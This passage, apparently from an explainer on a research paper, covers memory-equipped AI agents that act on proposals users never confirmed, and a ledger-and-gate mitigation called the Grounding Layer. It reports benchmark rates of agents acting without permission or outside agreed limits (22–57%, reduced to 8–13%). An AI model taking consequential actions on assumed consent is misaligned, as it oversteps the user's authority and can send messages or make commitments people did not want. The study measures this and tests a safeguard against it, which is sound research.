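The researchers' remedy, the Grounding Layer, adds an explicit version of Ann's fourth record to an existing memory system. After each session, a language model updates a ledger. Each entry contains a proposal, who made it, any limits on it, the words from the conversation that support it, and a status: confirmed, scoped, pending, revised or rejected. The assistant's own proposals stay pending until the user accepts them.

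Before the agent does anything with consequences, such as sending a message, a gate finds the relevant ledger entry and applies fixed rules. The agent may act on a confirmed arrangement but must ask about a pending one. If the gate allows the action, a further check retrieves six relevant exchanges from the original conversation, in case the ledger has missed a proposal or a change of mind.

The Grounding Layer improved Sensitivity in all ten combinations of two models and five kinds of memory. With the full history, DeepSeek's Sensitivity rose from 0.06 to 0.56 and Qwen's from 0.13 to 0.49. Across the ten combinations, the rate at which agents acted without permission or outside the agreed limits fell from 22–57% to 8–13%. With the layer, Sensitivity ranged from 0.36 to 0.56, so even the best combination got about 44% of pairs wrong.

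To isolate the ledger's contribution, the researchers built a version with the same rules and the same access to the original conversation but no ledger. With MemOS, adding the ledger raised DeepSeek's Sensitivity from 0.27 to 0.44 and Qwen's from 0.36 to 0.41, though Qwen's increase could be due to chance. For Qwen, most of the benefit came from having to check before acting. The ledger also uses almost the same categories as the benchmark, so the benchmark is a favourable test of it.

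### What counts as acceptance

The low scores depend partly on the benchmark's choice to count acting without asking as an error whenever the user ignored the proposal. In the simplest version of Stalnaker's theory, by contrast, a remark that nobody disputes becomes common ground. Human annotators agreed with the actions the benchmark treats as correct 88% of the time, and most disagreements were about whether an assistant may act if it states what it has assumed. Allowing this raised the Sensitivity of Hermes with Qwen from 0.21 to 0.37 but made little or no difference to the other three assistants. Even then, Hermes with Qwen carried out accepted proposals only 10 percentage points more often than ignored ones.

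Real users are also less explicit than the simulated ones. The researchers examined 395 proposals chatbots had made in real conversations. Users explicitly accepted 7% of them, ignored 24%, and simply carried on with what the chatbot had proposed in 41% of cases. For example, if an assistant offers to register someone for in-person sessions from now on, the user may answer, "Email me the schedule and the address." This reply suggests that the user agrees to this registration but leaves open whether they want in-person sessions every time.

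When the researchers put replies like this into 40 of their scenarios, DeepSeek later acted without asking 31% of the time, the same rate as when the user had ignored the proposal. When the user had explicitly accepted it, the rate was 43%. The researchers did not score these actions as right or wrong, because it is unclear from the conversation whether the user had agreed to a standing rule.
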